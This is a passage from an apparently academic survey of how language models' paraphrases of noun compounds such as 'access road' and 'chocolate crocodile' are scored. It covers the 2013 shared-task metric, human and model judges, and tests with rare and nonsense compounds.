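*Cutting* and *cuts* share *cut*, so they score (6/11)², or 0.297. The formula is a rough way to credit different forms of the same word. *Road* and *roads* score 0.79, but *buys* and *bought* score 0 because they share only their first letter. *Produced* and *provided* score 0.14 for sharing *pro*, although they mean different things.

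The scorer then compares every run of words in the system's paraphrase, from single words to pairs, triples and so on, with the best match of the same length in the reference paraphrase. A run earns the sum of its word matches, but only if each of its words has at least a partial match. Compared with itself, "road for access" earns 3 points for its single words, 4 for its two pairs and 3 for the whole phrase, for a total of 10. A four-word phrase compared with itself earns 20, and a five-word phrase earns 35.

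The scorer divides the overlap between the two phrases by the larger of their scores against themselves, which gives a result between 0 and 1. A system therefore loses points for both extra and missing words.

Replacing one word with a synonym can greatly lower a paraphrase's score. Suppose the reference for *steam train* is "train powered by steam" and a system answers "train operated by steam". Three single words match, and so does the pair "by steam", which makes 5 points out of a possible 20, or 0.25. "Train destroyed by steam" would get the same score, even though its meaning is wrong.

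### Why the vaguer answer wins

The scorer also takes account of how popular each reference was. It multiplies the match by

R / (R + n)

where n is the reference's rank and R is 8. The most popular paraphrase has rank 0 and a multiplier of 1, and a paraphrase at rank 5 has a multiplier of 8/13, or 0.615. For each of the system's answers, the scorer picks the reference that gives the highest product.

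Coil and Shwartz use the example *access road* to criticize this arrangement. If "road for access" is the top reference, a system that gives exactly this answer scores 1, more than it would for the more specific "road that provides access." The longer phrase shares only two words with the top reference, so it scores 2/20, or 0.1, counting *that* as an ordinary word because it isn't a determiner here. If the longer phrase is itself a reference at rank 5, it scores 0.615.

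In the real data, the penalty for rank is usually milder than this. For the average test compound, only about eight of the 54 answers repeated an earlier one. With eight repeats, there can be at most three different vote counts above one, because paraphrases with two, three and four votes account for six repeats, and one with five votes would add four more, for a total of ten. For such a compound, a paraphrase that only one person wrote would therefore have rank 3 at worst and a multiplier of at least 8/11, or 0.73.

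Detailed answers lose more in the matching itself. A system that writes "road for access" has to choose only one word, because the other two come from the compound. If it writes "road that gives access", its best match is "road that provides access", and it gets 0.25 before the multiplier. People can word a detailed explanation in many ways, so a good one often has no exact match among the references.

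### One-to-one and many-to-one

The scorer compares a system's list of paraphrases with a reference list in two ways. In one-to-one matching, which the organizers call isomorphic, each reference can match only one answer. The scorer goes down the system's list in order, matches each answer with an unused reference, and adds up the match scores. It then divides the sum by the highest total the reference list allows, as Ponkiya and colleagues explain. In many-to-one matching, or non-isomorphic, several answers can match the same reference, and the final score is the average match score over all the system's answers.

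The two methods can give very different results. Suppose *access road* has only two references, "road for access" at rank 0 and "road that provides access" at rank 1.

| System's answers, in order | One-to-one | Many-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| road for access | 53% | 100% |
| road for access; road to access | 58% | 60% |
| road to access; road for access | 15% | 60% |
| road for access; road that provides access | 100% | 94% |

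In the third row, "road to access" comes first and uses up the reference that the next answer would have matched perfectly. Many-to-one matching ignores order, but it gives full marks for a single safe phrase, and adding a second correct answer lowers the score, as in the last row.

### Ten phrases for every compound

Hendrickx and colleagues included a baseline that paraphrased every compound in the same ten ways. It put the head first and the modifier last, joined by *of*, *in*, *for*, *with*, *on*, *about*, *has*, *to*, *used for* or *used in*. For *wine bar*, the paraphrases include "bar for wine" and "bar about wine".

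The table gives the 2013 results and later scores on the same test set. For Ponkiya and colleagues' system, the number of completions is how many times the language model T5 filled the gap between the two nouns.

| System | Year | One-to-one | Many-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFS | 2013 | 23.1 | 17.9 |
| IIITH | 2013 | 23.1 | 25.8 |
| MELODI, both nouns | 2013 | 13.0 | 54.8 |
| MELODI, head only | 2013 | 13.6 | 53.6 |
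| *Ten fixed phrases* | 2013 | 13.8 | 40.6 |
| Shwartz and Dagan | 2018 | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| Ponkiya and colleagues, 1 completion | 2020 | 2.9 | 80.1 |
| The same, 4 completions | 2020 | 6.2 | 68.8 |
| The same, 80 completions | 2020 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| The same, 100 completions | 2020 | 29.7 | 29.2 |

No team in 2013 beat the fixed list on both measures. SFS and IIITH beat it only on one-to-one matching, and MELODI only on many-to-one. This reflects badly on both the systems and the scoring method, since a list that ignores the compound should not score 40.6.

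Much of the difference between the systems comes from how many answers they gave. SFS kept up to 60 candidates per compound, which helped it cover the references but lowered its average score. Shwartz and Dagan describe MELODI as conservative because it gave a few common paraphrases rather than many specific ones.

The T5 rows show the same effect within one system, where only the number of completions changes. From 1 to 100 completions, the many-to-one score falls by 51 points and the one-to-one score rises by 27. The one-to-one score has to start low, because a single perfect answer can earn only about 2 or 3% of the total for a compound with 45 references.

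At 80 completions, T5 scored higher than Shwartz and Dagan's model on both measures, by 0.3 and 2.1 points. Those margins are small for 181 compounds, though T5 also stayed ahead at the other settings up to 100. Surprisingly, the small version of T5, with 60 million parameters, scored better than the versions with 220 million and 770 million. Ponkiya and colleagues name the small version in their text but label it "base" in their results table. Larger models generally have more knowledge of the world, and if that made their paraphrases more specific, the scorer may have penalized them for it.

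Shwartz and Dagan's score is easier to interpret because they also tested a version that only looked up paraphrases in the model's training data. That version scored 3.8 and 16.1. It found paraphrases for a third of the compounds, so if it had covered all of them equally well, the 3.8 would have risen to about 11. The trained model scored 28.2, and its ability to generalize probably explains much of the difference between 11 and 28.2.

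They also examined a sample of the references their model failed to produce. Of these, 30% were longer than five words, the model's limit. About another third had little to do with meaning, since 25% were prepositional phrases with an article, such as "mutation of a gene", and 10% had a noun in another form, such as "holding of shares".

Ponkiya and colleagues list 17 of their system's answers for *pay policy*. Seven had no match among the references, including "policy governing pay" and "policy covering pay". The other ten had a partial match of at most 25%. One of these was the nonsensical "policy used to pay pay", which therefore scored higher than "policy governing pay". By the published formula, any answer containing both nouns should get some credit, so other answers had presumably used up the references before the seven were scored.

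### T5 wins on the metrics and loses with people

On their revised data, Coil and Shwartz dropped the popularity ranking and used this formula:

score = average over compounds [ average over paraphrases p [ highest m(p, r) over references r ] ]

Each of the model's paraphrases gets the score of its closest reference. These scores are averaged for each compound, and then over all compounds. The function m can be any measure of how similar two texts are, and Coil and Shwartz used three:

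- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps.
- METEOR matches individual words, and can also match word forms and synonyms.
- BERTScore compares embeddings of the words in context, so different words with similar meanings can match.

The formula is a many-to-one match without the popularity multiplier. Coil and Shwartz had each model generate as many paraphrases as there were references, about 44 per compound on average. A model therefore could not score well by giving a single paraphrase, but it could still do so by repeating one good paraphrase.

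Coil and Shwartz deleted generic references, so generic answers no longer have an exact match, but they still score fairly well. "Road for access" shares two words, in the same order, with the reference "road that provides access". Those are two of the answer's three words and two of the reference's four, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 57 out of 100.

Coil and Shwartz used the formula to score paraphrases from their trained T5 and from GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), and also paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge them. For each compound, the workers saw five paraphrases from each model in random order and marked each one as acceptable or not. Three workers judged each set, and the majority decided.

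| Model | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 69.81 | 65.96 | 95.31 | 65.35% |
| GPT-3 | 56.27 | 47.31 | 91.94 | 95.64% |

T5 scored highest on all three automatic measures, leading by nearly 19 points on ROUGE-L. But the workers rejected about a third of its paraphrases, compared with fewer than one in twenty of GPT-3's. This 30-point difference in rejection rates is too large to be due to chance, even with only 110 compounds.

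The answers for *reflex action* show how this happened. T5 wrote "action performed to perform reflexes", and GPT-3 wrote "a sudden, involuntary response to a stimulus". Suppose one of the references was "action done by reflex". T5's answer contains *action* and a form of *reflex*, while GPT-3's shares no words with the reference. A measure based on shared words would therefore score T5's answer higher, even though GPT-3's is better.

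Coil and Shwartz conclude that T5 had learned the style of the references, so its paraphrases resembled them more closely without being more correct. They had added synonyms to the references to reduce the penalty for different wording, but synonyms for *done* or *performed* do not help an answer that leaves out both nouns.

BERTScore should have done better, since it compares meanings rather than spellings, but it still works word by word, and nothing in GPT-3's definition corresponds closely to *reflex*. It also scored T5 higher, though by a smaller margin of about three points. English BERTScores usually cluster near the top of the scale, so small differences can matter.

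Differences in style may not be the whole problem. Kazakouskaya, Mickus and Siewert (2025), in *Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages*, trained models to write Belarusian dictionary definitions and had a native speaker rate the results for 77 words. The models all learned from the same dictionary, so their definitions should have been similar in style, but the automatic scores still corresponded only weakly to how informative the definitions were. The rank correlation was 0.13 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences much as the 2013 scorer did, and 0.26 for BERTScore. The best measure, chrF++, reached 0.40, probably because it also counts shared sequences of letters, which helps in a language whose words have many endings.

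### What "acceptable" leaves out

The human judgment is more believable than the automatic one, but 95.64% is not a precise measure of how well GPT-3 interpreted compounds, because the workers decided only whether each paraphrase was acceptable. GPT-3's definition of *reflex action* is acceptable, for example, but doesn't state how a reflex is related to an action. The 2013 rules were awkward, but they required systems to connect the two nouns.

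A yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a vague paraphrase from a good one. "Road for access" and "road that provides access" are both acceptable. The human judges could not give a lower score to the kind of generic paraphrase that Coil and Shwartz had removed from the references without rejecting it entirely. Some judges may have rejected vague answers while others accepted them.

Majority voting hides disagreement among workers. If each of the three workers independently had an 87% chance of accepting any given GPT-3 paraphrase, majorities would accept about 95% of the paraphrases. Real paraphrases vary in quality, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a 95% score is compatible with fairly frequent objections from individual workers. Coil and Shwartz don't report how often the workers agreed.

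There is also no human score to compare it with, because the workers did not judge any human paraphrases of these 110 compounds. We don't know whether people would have scored 99% or 85%. Workers did judge human paraphrases in a separate test with rarer compounds. Coil and Shwartz looked at a sample and found that the workers had marked a fair number of reasonable but imperfect paraphrases as incorrect. They recommend that future studies rate several qualities separately.

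Even without these problems, the test could no longer distinguish between good models. GPT-3 scored less than five points below the maximum, and some of that gap may be due to mistakes by the judges.

Kazakouskaya and colleagues used a scale that would address part of the difficulty. They scored informativeness as 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for definitions that are too broad, incomplete or only partly informative. "Road for access" would score 0.5. They scored fluency separately, which was important because a judge impressed by fluent writing would have badly overrated the model trained on 1% of the data. That model scored 0.78 for fluency but only 0.32 for informativeness, compared with 0.86 and 0.60 when trained on all the data.

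They also recorded whether a definition was circular, meaning that it used the headword or a related form. This criterion would need changing for noun compounds, because "oil made from olives" is a good paraphrase of *olive oil* and uses both of its nouns. "Action performed to perform reflexes" is faulty because the words between the nouns add nothing. An examiner could ask whether the paraphrase states a relation that holds between the two nouns and whether it would help someone who didn't know the compound.

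### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to grade the answers. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of model judges and people on noun compounds, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of text. Recent noun compound tests have tended to avoid grading free answers by using multiple choice. *Enhanced Noun-Noun Compound Interpretation through Textual Enrichment* (Ye, Tu and Pustejovsky, 2025) says this format gives more controlled results.

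The closest task is writing dictionary definitions. In *Towards Automated Lexicography*, Ide, Nohejl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o define 100 Japanese words, four of which they dropped because the reference definitions were faulty. People and two newer models graded the definitions from 0 to 100 on four criteria. Precision was the share of the definitions that described a real sense of the word, and recall was the share of the word's real senses that the definitions covered. The other two criteria were whether the senses were distinct and whether the definitions followed the style guidelines.

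They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two judges put all the items in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the judges agree on which item is better in 80% of pairs.

| Compared with human graders | Overall | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.674 | 0.563 | 0.539 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.556 | 0.483 | 0.256 |
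| BERTScore (F1) | 0.329 | 0.151 | 0.078 |
| BLEU | 0.312 | 0.097 | 0.040 |
| Another human grader | 0.577 | 0.533 | 0.465 |

GPT-5.5 agreed with human graders slightly more than they agreed with each other, and much more than the automatic measures did. Its overall figure is slightly inflated because it includes the style guidelines, a criterion that is mostly about formatting and on which both models reached 0.919. On precision and recall, which depend on meaning, GPT-5.5 still did as well as a human grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not, so one model's success as a judge doesn't mean another will do as well.

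GPT-5.5 also had reference definitions that a professional lexicographer had checked, and detailed instructions for calculating each score. It therefore compared meanings with those references rather than working out what each word meant. The same approach might work for noun compounds, since a capable model should be able to match "train operated by steam" with "train powered by steam". It would be less reliable for a valid paraphrase whose meaning is missing from the references, such as "discussion by group" in Shwartz and Dagan's sample.

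Results on paraphrases themselves are less clear. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword test questions and then grade its own paraphrases from 1 to 5. Its grade matched the rounded average of three people's grades 83% of the time. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes small differences less than large ones, was 0.678, compared with 0.781 between the people. But the rank correlation was only 0.447, so GPT-4o was much worse at telling which paraphrases people preferred.

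This is probably because almost all the paraphrases were good. About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5, which left little difference to rank. Romanou and colleagues had mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to show the graders what the low end of the scale looked like. These are easy to spot, which may account for much of the agreement measured by kappa. Rewording a question is also a different task from explaining a compound, because the question already states everything the paraphrase has to express.

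Another risk is that a model judge will favour its own paraphrases. *Play Favorites* (2025) presents a method for measuring this bias. It also found that model judges' scores followed human scores more closely on qualities that people agreed about. Model judges may therefore follow human scores less closely on noun compounds, where people often disagree about the relation and sometimes about the meaning itself.

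Agreement among several model judges does not solve this, because models can share a standard that differs from people's. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people. Yet each model's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average.

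Agreement among the human raters in that study was as low as 0.09 (alpha), which makes the average of three people's scores so unreliable that even an ideal judge would probably correlate with it at only about 0.5. But the raters' scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale at least 87% of the time, so alpha makes their disagreement look worse than it was.

Simple percentages of agreement can mislead in the other direction. The workers accepted 95.64% of GPT-3's paraphrases and 65.35% of T5's, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them at those same rates. To find out whether a language model can grade paraphrases of noun compounds, researchers would have to test it on plenty of wrong and vague paraphrases as well as good ones, and have several people grade the same set.

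## New compounds and the question of copying

Human judges accepted more than 95% of GPT-3's paraphrases of established compounds, but a model that had only memorized definitions could have scored just as high. For a transparent compound like *olive oil*, recalling the meaning and working it out give the same answer. For an idiom the answers differ, but only because working it out gives the wrong one, as when Shwartz and Dagan's model interpreted *monkey business* as a business that buys or raises monkeys.

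The obvious remedy is to ask about compounds that nobody has explained before. *Understanding Karma Police*, a study of how plausible people find noun compounds, argues that if a compound never occurs in a body of text, its meaning can't come from experience of its use there, so it has to come from the parts. But the parts may already be familiar from other compounds. The study's method could represent a new compound only if the modifier had already occurred as a modifier elsewhere. Likewise, someone who knows *chocolate bunny* will find *chocolate crocodile* easier to interpret.

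A model can't have memorized the definition of a new compound, but it could still interpret the compound by analogy with one it knows. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because a model that used analogy would be doing more than reciting a definition, and Shen and Baayen think people interpret compounds the same way.

### 105 compounds that hardly anyone writes

For their test of unfamiliar compounds, Coil and Shwartz wanted noun pairs that people could easily understand but that were rare or absent on the web. They started from a collection by Prajit Dhar and Lonneke van der Plas, which includes noun pairs that first appeared in Google's records of word sequences after 2000. GPT-3 had learned from recent text and could have seen these pairs, so Coil and Shwartz took the 500 that were rarest in C4, a very large collection of cleaned-up web pages. They removed names, misspellings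 and fragments of longer expressions, and kept the 83 compounds for which they could think of a plausible meaning.

Twenty-two of the 105 compounds came from Twitter, where the researchers expected people to improvise more. They accepted Twitter compounds that occurred up to 250 times in C4, so some of the 105 are uncommon rather than new.

Paid workers paraphrased the compounds, giving their best guess if they didn't know a compound. GPT-3 got the same kind of few-shot prompt as before, with examples from the established compounds. Workers then judged both sets of paraphrases and accepted 83.81% of GPT-3's and 73.33% of the human ones.

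Those percentages are exactly 88 and 77 out of 105, so the difference is probably eleven compounds. Coil and Shwartz call GPT-3 significantly better than people, but if the two sets of answers were independent samples, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Coil and Shwartz also doubt that 73.33% is the best people can do. The pay again rewarded speed and guessing, and thinking of a meaning for a new compound takes time. They cite an experiment by Louise Connell and Dermot Lynott with 27 new compounds, in which people decided quickly whether a phrase made sense, apparently from cues such as whether the nouns belonged to the same topic. People took longer to say what the phrase meant, probably because they had to imagine the thing it named. The judges also rejected some reasonable paraphrases.

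The test's design supports these doubts, because Coil and Shwartz kept only compounds for which they had found a plausible meaning. People with time and a reason to try should therefore do much better than 73%. The result shows that GPT-3 did at least as well as hurried workers paid twelve cents per compound.

The judges rejected 4% of GPT-3's paraphrases for established compounds and 16% for rare ones. That increase is too large to be chance, and it is what we would expect if GPT-3 had relied on remembered definitions. But rare compounds are presumably harder for people too, and nobody measured how well people paraphrase the established ones. If the rejection rate for human paraphrases would have risen by the same amount, the increase is not evidence that GPT-3 relied on memory.

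Remembered definitions alone also don't easily explain an 84% success rate, since most of these compounds barely occur on the web. They seem to explain the failures better. For example, GPT-3 described *chocolate crocodile* as an African reptile, which is a good definition of *crocodile* but leaves out *chocolate*.

### Do the words come from the web?

To test for copying directly, Coil and Shwartz split GPT-3's paraphrases into sequences of three, four and five words and counted how often each sequence occurred in C4. Between 34% and 94% of the sequences occurred there, depending on their length and the set of compounds, and three-word sequences were the most common.

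For established compounds, sequences from correct paraphrases occurred in C4 more often than sequences from incorrect ones. But for rare compounds, the incorrect paraphrases overlapped more with C4, and sequences from correct ones tended not to occur there at all. Coil and Shwartz infer that copying helps with familiar compounds but is less useful for new ones. They go further in their conclusion, attributing GPT-3's success largely to copying definitions or parts of them.

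The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim. Short word sequences recur in ordinary prose even when nobody is copying. Someone who has never seen the compound *chocolate crocodile* might explain it as "chocolate in the shape of a crocodile". That phrase contains five three-word sequences, such as "in the shape" and "of a crocodile", and all five must be fairly common on the web. Even the five-word sequence "in the shape of a" is a stock phrase. Counting such matches could therefore make an original answer look almost entirely copied.

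Copying isn't needed to explain the opposite patterns either. Coil and Shwartz chose the rare compounds because their nouns rarely appear side by side in C4. A correct paraphrase has to connect those nouns, as "crocodile made of chocolate" does, and few people have had reason to write that. An answer that ignores one of the nouns is likely to consist of common phrases, because people often write about crocodiles. For *olive oil*, the correct paraphrase is itself a common phrase. The count may therefore measure how often people write about a thing rather than where GPT-3 got its words.

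A comparison with human writers would help settle this. Coil and Shwartz had human paraphrases of the same 105 compounds, written by people who were presumably not copying from the web. They do not report how many of the word sequences in those paraphrases also appear in C4, a figure that would show how much overlap to expect without copying.

The differences may also be smaller than they look. For established compounds, 97% of the sequences found in C4 came from correct paraphrases, compared with 80% for rare compounds. But the judges had accepted about 96% of all paraphrases for established compounds and 84% for rare ones. If copying had nothing to do with correctness, and the paraphrases were of similar length, we would expect about the same 96% and 84% among the sequences found in C4. The actual figures differ from these by one and four points. Those differences rest on only about 24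 incorrect paraphrases for established compounds and, if each rare compound had one paraphrase, 17 for rare ones.

Finally, C4 is only a substitute for GPT-3's training data, which outside researchers cannot search. GPT-3 also learned from books, Wikipedia and other web text, so a sequence missing from C4 may still have been in its training data. The count would also miss a remembered definition in slightly different words. The method can therefore miss copying, and it can also report copying where there is none.

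Open models allow a better check. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested several models, including OLMo, on invented languages. They chose OLMo for its openness, and searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in a few unrelated contexts. Nobody seems to have run a similar search for a set of new compounds and their likely paraphrases.

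### From *stew skillet* to *gmtomflxri putrlv*

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3 for memorization by removing familiar words. They began with Levin's invented compounds. When people interpret these, they usually mention an event if the head noun is an artifact, and habitat or appearance if both nouns are natural kinds. Li and colleagues asked whether GPT-3 follows the same pattern and, if so, whether it uses the categories "artifact" and "natural kind" or only what it has learned about particular words.

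In their first experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-3 (an instruction-trained version of its largest model, Davinci) explain the same 38 compounds as Levin's participants. They used three prompts: a plain question, a form with a blank for the explanation, and the same form preceded by three compounds with human explanations. They ran each prompt at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The three researchers then sorted the 456 answers by type without seeing the prompt or the temperature.

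They then compared GPT-3's answers with people's. For each of the four combinations of head and modifier, they calculated the separate percentages of answers that mentioned an event, an appearance or a habitat, and correlated GPT-3's three percentages with the human ones. The average of the four correlations was high in every condition, reaching 0.93 with the three solved examples and a temperature of 0.7.

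Two sets of three numbers can easily correlate highly by chance. People mentioned an event, appearance and habitat in 93%, 7% and 0% of answers for compounds like *stew skillet*. A model that mentioned them in 60%, 25% and 15% of answers would still get a correlation of 0.99. A high average across the four combinations is harder to get. A program that always mentioned an event would average only 0.49, because it would be badly wrong about compounds like *stream vegetable*. To average 0.93, GPT-3 must have reached at least 0.72 on each combination, so it did change the type of its answer to suit the compound.

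Two answers of the same type can differ in meaning. GPT-3 described a *duck screen* as netting that keeps ducks out, and one person described it as camouflage for duck hunters. For *water spatula*, GPT-3 suggested a kitchen utensil for moving liquids, and a person suggested a toy for splashing people at the pool. All four answers describe a purpose, so each pair counts as agreement.

GPT-3 also gave fewer unusable answers than people did when the prompt included solved examples. Li and colleagues excluded at most about 5% of its answers in that case, compared with nearly 18% of the human ones. When the prompt had only the blank form and no examples, they excluded between 29% and 37% of GPT-3's answers. One excluded answer described a *stew chickpea* as a stew made with chickpeas, which reverses the head and the modifier.

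Levin's materials might have been in GPT-3's training data, so the second experiment used new compounds that shared no words with Levin's, such as *elephant necktie* and *Biden burrito*. When shown solved examples, GPT-3 still gave few unusable answers. There were no human answers to compare GPT-3's with.

The third experiment replaced the words in each new compound with nonsense strings. Each prompt defined a familiar compound and its parts, such as *strawberry*, *cookie* and *strawberry cookie*. It then defined two strings, *gmtomflxri* and *putrlv*, and GPT-3 had to say what a *gmtomflxri putrlv* was. The two definitions described real words that the prompt left out. If a gmtomflxri was a tropical yellow fruit and a putrlv was a piece of furniture, the hidden compound was *banana table*, which GPT-3 defined as a banana without having seen either word. There were 64 hidden compounds, 16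 for each of four familiar ones.

At the lowest temperature, which worked best, Li and colleagues excluded about a third of the answers. Roughly 30% of the excluded answers, or about one in ten of all answers, reversed the head and the modifier. Others were vague, joined the two definitions without relating them, or repeated the example from the prompt, as when GPT-3 defined a hidden *cider nut* as a coffee bean.

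Among the usable answers, the average correlation with Levin's human data fell to 0.105. The published percentages show where the answers differed from the human data. The last column below gives the four recalculated correlations, whose average matches the published figure to within rounding.

| Head | Modifier | People, real words: event / appearance / habitat | GPT-3, nonsense strings: event / appearance / habitat | Correlation |
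|---|---|---|---|---|
| artifact | artifact | 93 / 7 / 0 | 35 / 8 / 57 | 0.00 |
| artifact | natural kind | 88 / 12 / 0 | 47 / 0 / 53 | 0.29 |
| natural kind | artifact | 66 / 34 / 0 | 74 / 17 / 7 | 0.93 |
| natural kind | natural kind | 15 / 34 / 51 | 33 / 18 / 21 | −0.80 |

GPT-3 followed the human pattern closely for one combination and went against it for another. It differed from the human pattern mainly by mentioning location in more than half of its answers about artifacts. On this measure it did worse than a program that always mentioned an event.

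Li and colleagues found no convincing evidence that GPT-3 reasons about artifacts and natural kinds as categories, and they conclude that it may have learned how particular words behave. This wording is careful, because failing to find evidence of an ability does not show that the ability is missing.

### What nonsense strings add to the task

The low correlation would be more damaging if people had been given the same nonsense strings. Levin's participants interpreted other compounds, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages for these. One hidden compound was *bedroom scissors*, which the prompt presented as a room with furniture and a tool with blades. Many people would probably interpret this as scissors for use in a bedroom or scissors kept in one, and the second answer counts as location. Other hidden modifiers for artifacts were *garden* and the *trunk* of a car, which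 also suggest a place. The solved example in a quarter of the prompts was *tree frog*, a frog that lives in trees, which could also have pushed GPT-3 toward location interpretations.

The definitions also left out most of what a reader would normally use. Li and colleagues shortened them so that GPT-3 could not guess the hidden words. *Kangaroo* became "a mammal" and *gear* became "a wheel", so GPT-3 had to interpret *kangaroo gear* as "mammal wheel". Someone who knows that kangaroos jump and have pouches can think of several meanings for *kangaroo gear*, but "mammal wheel" offers few clues. This was deliberate, because the experiment tested whether the two broad categories are enough to guide interpretation. But interpreting a compound usually takes more specific knowledge, as with *caffeine headache* and *ice-cream headache*.

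Strange words can also make an otherwise easy task hard. *DecompSR* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, compared questions in English with similar questions in a nonsense vocabulary. On one-step questions, GPT-4o got 99% right in English and 37% in nonsense. The reasoning model o4-mini fell from 99% to 51%. Both models could do one-step spatial reasoning, so most of the loss must come from the vocabulary. The comparison with Li's experiment is not exact, because the models in *DecompSR* had to work out what the nonsense words meant from parallel examples, while GPT-3 was given a definition of each word.

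Models can do well with new definitions when the words are ordinary. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) tested GPT-4o on ten invented expressions, such as "to wink at Pringles", and defined each expression as a whole in the prompt. GPT-4o correctly interpreted new uses of all ten, but it had to apply a meaning it was given rather than build one from the parts.

A much newer model also had trouble with made-up words. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, among others, on adjectives like *asleep*, which English speakers don't put before a noun (they don't say "the asleep child"). The models followed this pattern for familiar adjectives but did not extend it to invented ones. People do extend it, though the study notes that they may recognize an invented adjective as the *asleep* type when a model doesn't. On another task, in which a familiar construction forces an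 unusual reading on a word, larger models interpreted new combinations more as people do.

The nonsense task therefore measures at least three things: learning two words from short definitions, keeping track of which string is which, and choosing a relation from broad categories. Success would have been strong evidence that GPT-3 can interpret a compound without prior knowledge of its words. Failure could come from difficulty with any of the three. The reversals are the most informative errors because the solved example showed GPT-3 which noun was the head, but a model that confused the two strings would make the same mistake as one that didn't know the rule.

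The comparison with people also has a gap. In Levin's data, human answers differ by category, but people may reach them from what they know about stews, skillets and squash, without using the category "artifact". Li and colleagues raise this possibility for GPT-3, and it also applies to Levin's participants.

### What later studies found

Several later studies look at new compounds, though not all use newer models. Chen, Poeppel and Zuanazzi (2023), in *Meaning creation in novel noun-noun compounds*, used GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, all older than GPT-3. They had people explain compounds such as *devil salary* in their own words and distinguished active readings from passive ones. A *doctor charity*, an example from *A Dataset of 108 Novel Noun-Noun Compound Words*, might be a charity that helps doctors (active) or one run by doctors (passive). People took longer over passive readings. The models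 did not have to produce a meaning themselves. They could predict whether people would be able to interpret a compound and, to some extent, how much effort it would take, but they missed finer grammatical differences.

*Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models* (2025) examined embeddings, the numbers that represent text inside a model, in BERT and Llama-2-13b. It replaced compounds with paraphrases, such as *snowman* with "man made of snow", and measured how much the embedding changed. The change should be small if the model represents the compound with that meaning. Plausible paraphrases changed the embedding less than implausible ones, for both existing and new compounds. But the effect was much weaker for new compounds, and older, simpler models based on word contexts did better. That fits the idea that the two language models relied partly on memory of whole compounds. However,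 Llama-2 dates from 2023, and a model with a weak effect in its embeddings might still explain a compound well if asked.

GPT-4o almost certainly did not take its good explanations of invented German compounds from stored definitions, and *ChatGPT, what is a 'Glasanwalt'?* describes its approach as stable and compositional. But GPT-4o tends to follow each noun's usual pattern, and Li and colleagues could not rule out a similar explanation for GPT-3, that the model had learned how particular words behave in compounds. Gagné and Shoben's theory describes human readers in much the same way but gives the modifier the larger role.

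Rambelli and Bolognesi (2025), in *How analogy drives language comprehension*, compared a model with 24 native speakers of English and 34 Italian high-school students learning English. Both groups of people chose a relation for each of 252 compounds. Half were established, and the researchers made the rest by replacing the modifier with a broader word. The native speakers mostly agreed with one another, while the students' answers varied and tended to be more literal. For *product jug*, native speakers preferred a jug intended for a product, and students preferred a jug composed of one.

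The model, Qwen3-30b, got the same instructions. Its choices were closer to the native speakers' on established compounds, which Rambelli and Bolognesi attribute to memorization, and closer to the learners' on new ones. This is some evidence that the model handled the two kinds of compound differently. However, its answers were inconsistent, with 74.2% agreement across three runs, and this may explain some of its resemblance to the learners.

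Qwen3 explained *container phone* as a phone that uses a container, perhaps for storing data. It justified this by comparing the compound with *voice mail* and *measuring cup*, two of the study's examples of relations. Rambelli and Bolognesi treat the answer as a hallucination. It resembles GPT-3's tendency to borrow from the prompt, but *container phone* has no obvious meaning, so a strained explanation may be the best available.

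The invented-language study by Zimmerman and colleagues is a stronger challenge to the view that models only recombine familiar phrases. It has no noun compounds, but it used strange strings much as Li's third experiment did. The study tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen3, the last both with and without reasoning before answering. One task, which checked whether models merely echo a prompt, listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as *qw*. When GPT-4o was asked to write an ordinary English story, these made up only about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its typical output. When the prompt presented the same pairs as parts of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the share rose to 57%.

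In a harder task, the models translated between two invented languages by following about 15 rules for vocabulary, tense and word order. All of them came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, and Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes got it exactly right. Another version had about 17 rules, and its answers consisted mainly of digits and punctuation. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning typically scored 0.65. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

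These results make it unlikely that language models inherently struggle with nonsense strings, since at least one model newer than GPT-3 handled far more complicated definitions. The steep drop with digits and punctuation is also a reason for caution about Li's experiment, because unfamiliar symbols seem to be difficult in themselves. But the prompts in the invented-language study stated every rule the models needed, whereas a model interpreting a new compound has to supply the relation itself. The study therefore cannot show how well any of these models would interpret *chocolate crocodile*.

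As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of the current leading models on new English compounds. Even the March 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues used Chinese compounds and older models. Newer models may do better than GPT-3, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30b did.

Rerunning the old tests would not be enough, because Coil and Shwartz released their data in 2023 and Li and colleagues also put their materials online. The training data of any model trained since then may include the first paragraph of Coil and Shwartz's paper, which explains that a chocolate crocodile is a piece of chocolate shaped like a crocodile.

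## Choosing among fixed paraphrases

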